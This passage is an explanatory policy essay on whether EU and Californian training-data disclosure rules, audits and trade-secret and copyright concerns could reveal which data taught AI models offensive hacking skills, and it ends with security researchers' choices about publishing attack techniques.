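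This would help someone looking for a match. Most websites are small, so a site with a few thousand exploit write-ups might well be in the top 10%. But the European Commission does not ask for the exact mix of sources, and developers give the amount of text only as one of three very broad ranges. A summary could truthfully list GitHub without indicating how many fix commits the model was trained on, or how often. The summary also would not include any measurement of how the data affected the model.

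So far, the leading developers have disclosed even less than the template asks for. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from them in March 2026, although small open projects had produced them. The Swiss model Apertus earned top marks.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and many companies published their summaries just before or after. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, gave most of them a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. No company had listed the websites it crawled. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, the base of GPT-5.6-Cyber. AIAL was unsure why, and noted that one summary might legally cover both.

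Later that month, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary received a request, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Breaking the summary rule can cost a company 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models released before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

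The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is more relevant because it treats cyberattacks as one of the main risks to assess. Companies can sign the code or show that they meet the law in another way. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models, with test results and a high-level description of the training method and data. The AI Office might therefore learn that a model had practised on capture-the-flag tasks, but the public might not. The chapter also does not require companies to train an otherwise identical model without those tasks.

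According to Mondaq, the AI Office can also demand any additional information it needs to check compliance and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate the model itself. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the AI Office's first requests included questions about safety and independent evaluations, and that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The AI Office could probably use these powers to ask how much security practice a model had in reinforcement learning.

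### What Californian law requires

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish summaries of their training data. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* lists the required contents, including the datasets' sources and owners, their approximate size, collection dates, and any changes the developer made. A size for each dataset could be more informative than Europe's broad ranges. But a developer can still describe a collection in general terms, and *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

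The AI company xAI is challenging AB 2013 in court. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had argued in generalities and had not shown what was distinctive about its own datasets. xAI appealed, and *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the appeal judges appeared sceptical of its case at a hearing on 18 November. Popular AI found no published decision as of 28 November. AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, so even if California wins, the state's attorney general would have to enforce it through general unfair competition law.

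SB 53, the state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, deals with catastrophic risk from models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing such risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state. They can do all of this by testing the finished model, without knowing which training data gave it the ability to write exploits. The act also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a company's false claim that it kept cyber tasks out of training. Proving such a claim false would require the records described above.

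At best, these rules would help someone find a match or part of a source's provenance. None of them would show which data produced a dangerous skill. The AI Office could ask for results from twin models, but only a company that had already trained such models could provide them.

### Trade secrets, copyright and misuse

Companies have good reason to keep some of this private. The exact mix of training data is expensive to work out and easy to copy. A table showing the effect of each kind of data also has commercial value, since a rival who learned that fix commits greatly improve debugging could use more of them. But a table with only five broad categories would reveal much less than the exact mix, because a rival would still have to find, clean and balance the data.

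xAI's argument goes further. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from a group that supports the law, the company claims trade-secret protection even for material it obtained from other people. That seems too broad for a one-line description of a public archive. It is more persuasive for a set of hacking exercises that a developer paid experts to write.

Copyright is probably a stronger reason for developers not to disclose their training data. A public index of all training text would let any author look for their own work and sue. AIAL notes that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 over alleged scraping, and that Anthropic's training summary contained no information about the domains it had scraped. Security researchers can study exploits without settling that dispute. The results of a removal experiment contain scores and no copyrighted text, so a developer could publish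 them without listing any works. Authors also have a legitimate interest in knowing whether their work was used, which is why the European summary exists. A developer's fear of valid claims is a weak argument against keeping an index at all.

Misuse is the hardest objection to answer. The invented table above would help a careful developer decide what to leave out, but it would also help someone building an offensive model decide what to collect. Cheng and colleagues raised this worry about attribution in general. Publishing the measured effect of a broad category would reveal little new, which partly answers the objection. Anyone can already guess that capture-the-flag tasks teach hacking, and projects such as Cyber-Zero have published both the method and the gains.

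The reply is weaker for more detailed results. A ranked list of the thousand documents that most improved exploitation would save an attacker substantial work, as would the finding that one obscure type of exercise had a very large effect. It seems reasonable to publish effects for broad kinds of data and to keep document rankings, names of unusual sources and the tasks themselves confidential. Developers could privately share the details that others need to filter the same material.

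### Confidential access for auditors

An independent auditor could examine the details without publishing them. To look for matches, the auditor would search an index on the developer's own computers. To verify provenance, the auditor would check randomly chosen records against their original sources. To measure influence, the auditor would choose which data to leave out, have the developer train twin models, one with that data and one without, and then test both on flaws the developer had never seen.

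Anthropic already gave the UK AI Security Institute early checkpoints of Opus 5 to test. Similar access to the training data would let the institute look into the company's statement about cyber tasks.

The auditor would still depend on the developer's honesty about what is in the index. Cryptographic fingerprints could help, as they did for Anthropic's unpublished vulnerability reports. The developer would publish a fingerprint of each batch of data before training on it, so it couldn't quietly delete a file later. The auditor could then choose a short stretch of training, unknown to the developer in advance, rerun it from one saved checkpoint, and see whether the result closely matches the next checkpoint. If the developer had trained on extra exploit code during that stretch, the two would probably differ.

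Audits have their own risks. An index of hacking material with estimates of each item's effect on the model would tempt thieves, so the auditor should work on the developer's systems and take no copies. If the developer pays the auditor and picks the questions, the public has little reason to trust a favourable report. A court might also order an auditor to hand over evidence in a copyright case, which would make companies reluctant to cooperate. Even so, giving an auditor confidential access to the index and the detailed records looks better than publishing them or keeping them completely secret, provided that a regulator chooses the auditor and the auditor can publish its conclusions.

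### People who publish offensive research

The people whose work may have taught models to hack have had little say in any of this. Security researchers have long published new attack techniques so that others can learn from them and defenders can prepare. Patrick Fussell leads IBM's adversary simulation team, which attacks organisations with their permission. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, he writes that inexperienced attackers who read about a technique used to need time to build a test system, work through failures and gain practice, and defenders could use that time. He thinks models trained on published research are removing this delay.

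Fussell expects the most advanced work to move to private groups while basic teaching material stays public. He already sees conference speakers describing techniques without releasing the code, and toolmakers giving their tools only to people they have vetted. He acknowledges that newcomers will find it harder to learn, and that companies that build detection software from public research will have to find private sources. But he also expects professional testers' techniques to work for longer, and defenders in trusted groups to hear about attacks earlier.

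Researchers are making these decisions without knowing how much their articles matter to a model. Fussell calls the published research "fuel", an untested claim about its influence. Researchers would have good reason to be careful if removing security articles from the training data halved a model's ability to write exploits, but they would be giving up an open culture for little benefit if it barely changed that ability. Holding back an article might also work because a model with a search tool can read public articles during an attack, even ones it never trained on.

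A researcher may also want to keep an article open to people but out of training data. Anthropic says that its crawler, ClaudeBot, follows the standard instructions that website owners use to exclude crawlers. These instructions work only if the owner knows which crawlers to name, and AIAL found that some companies, including Mistral, had not identified theirs. They also don't cover copies on other websites. To exclude those copies, a developer would need provenance records that link each one to the original article.
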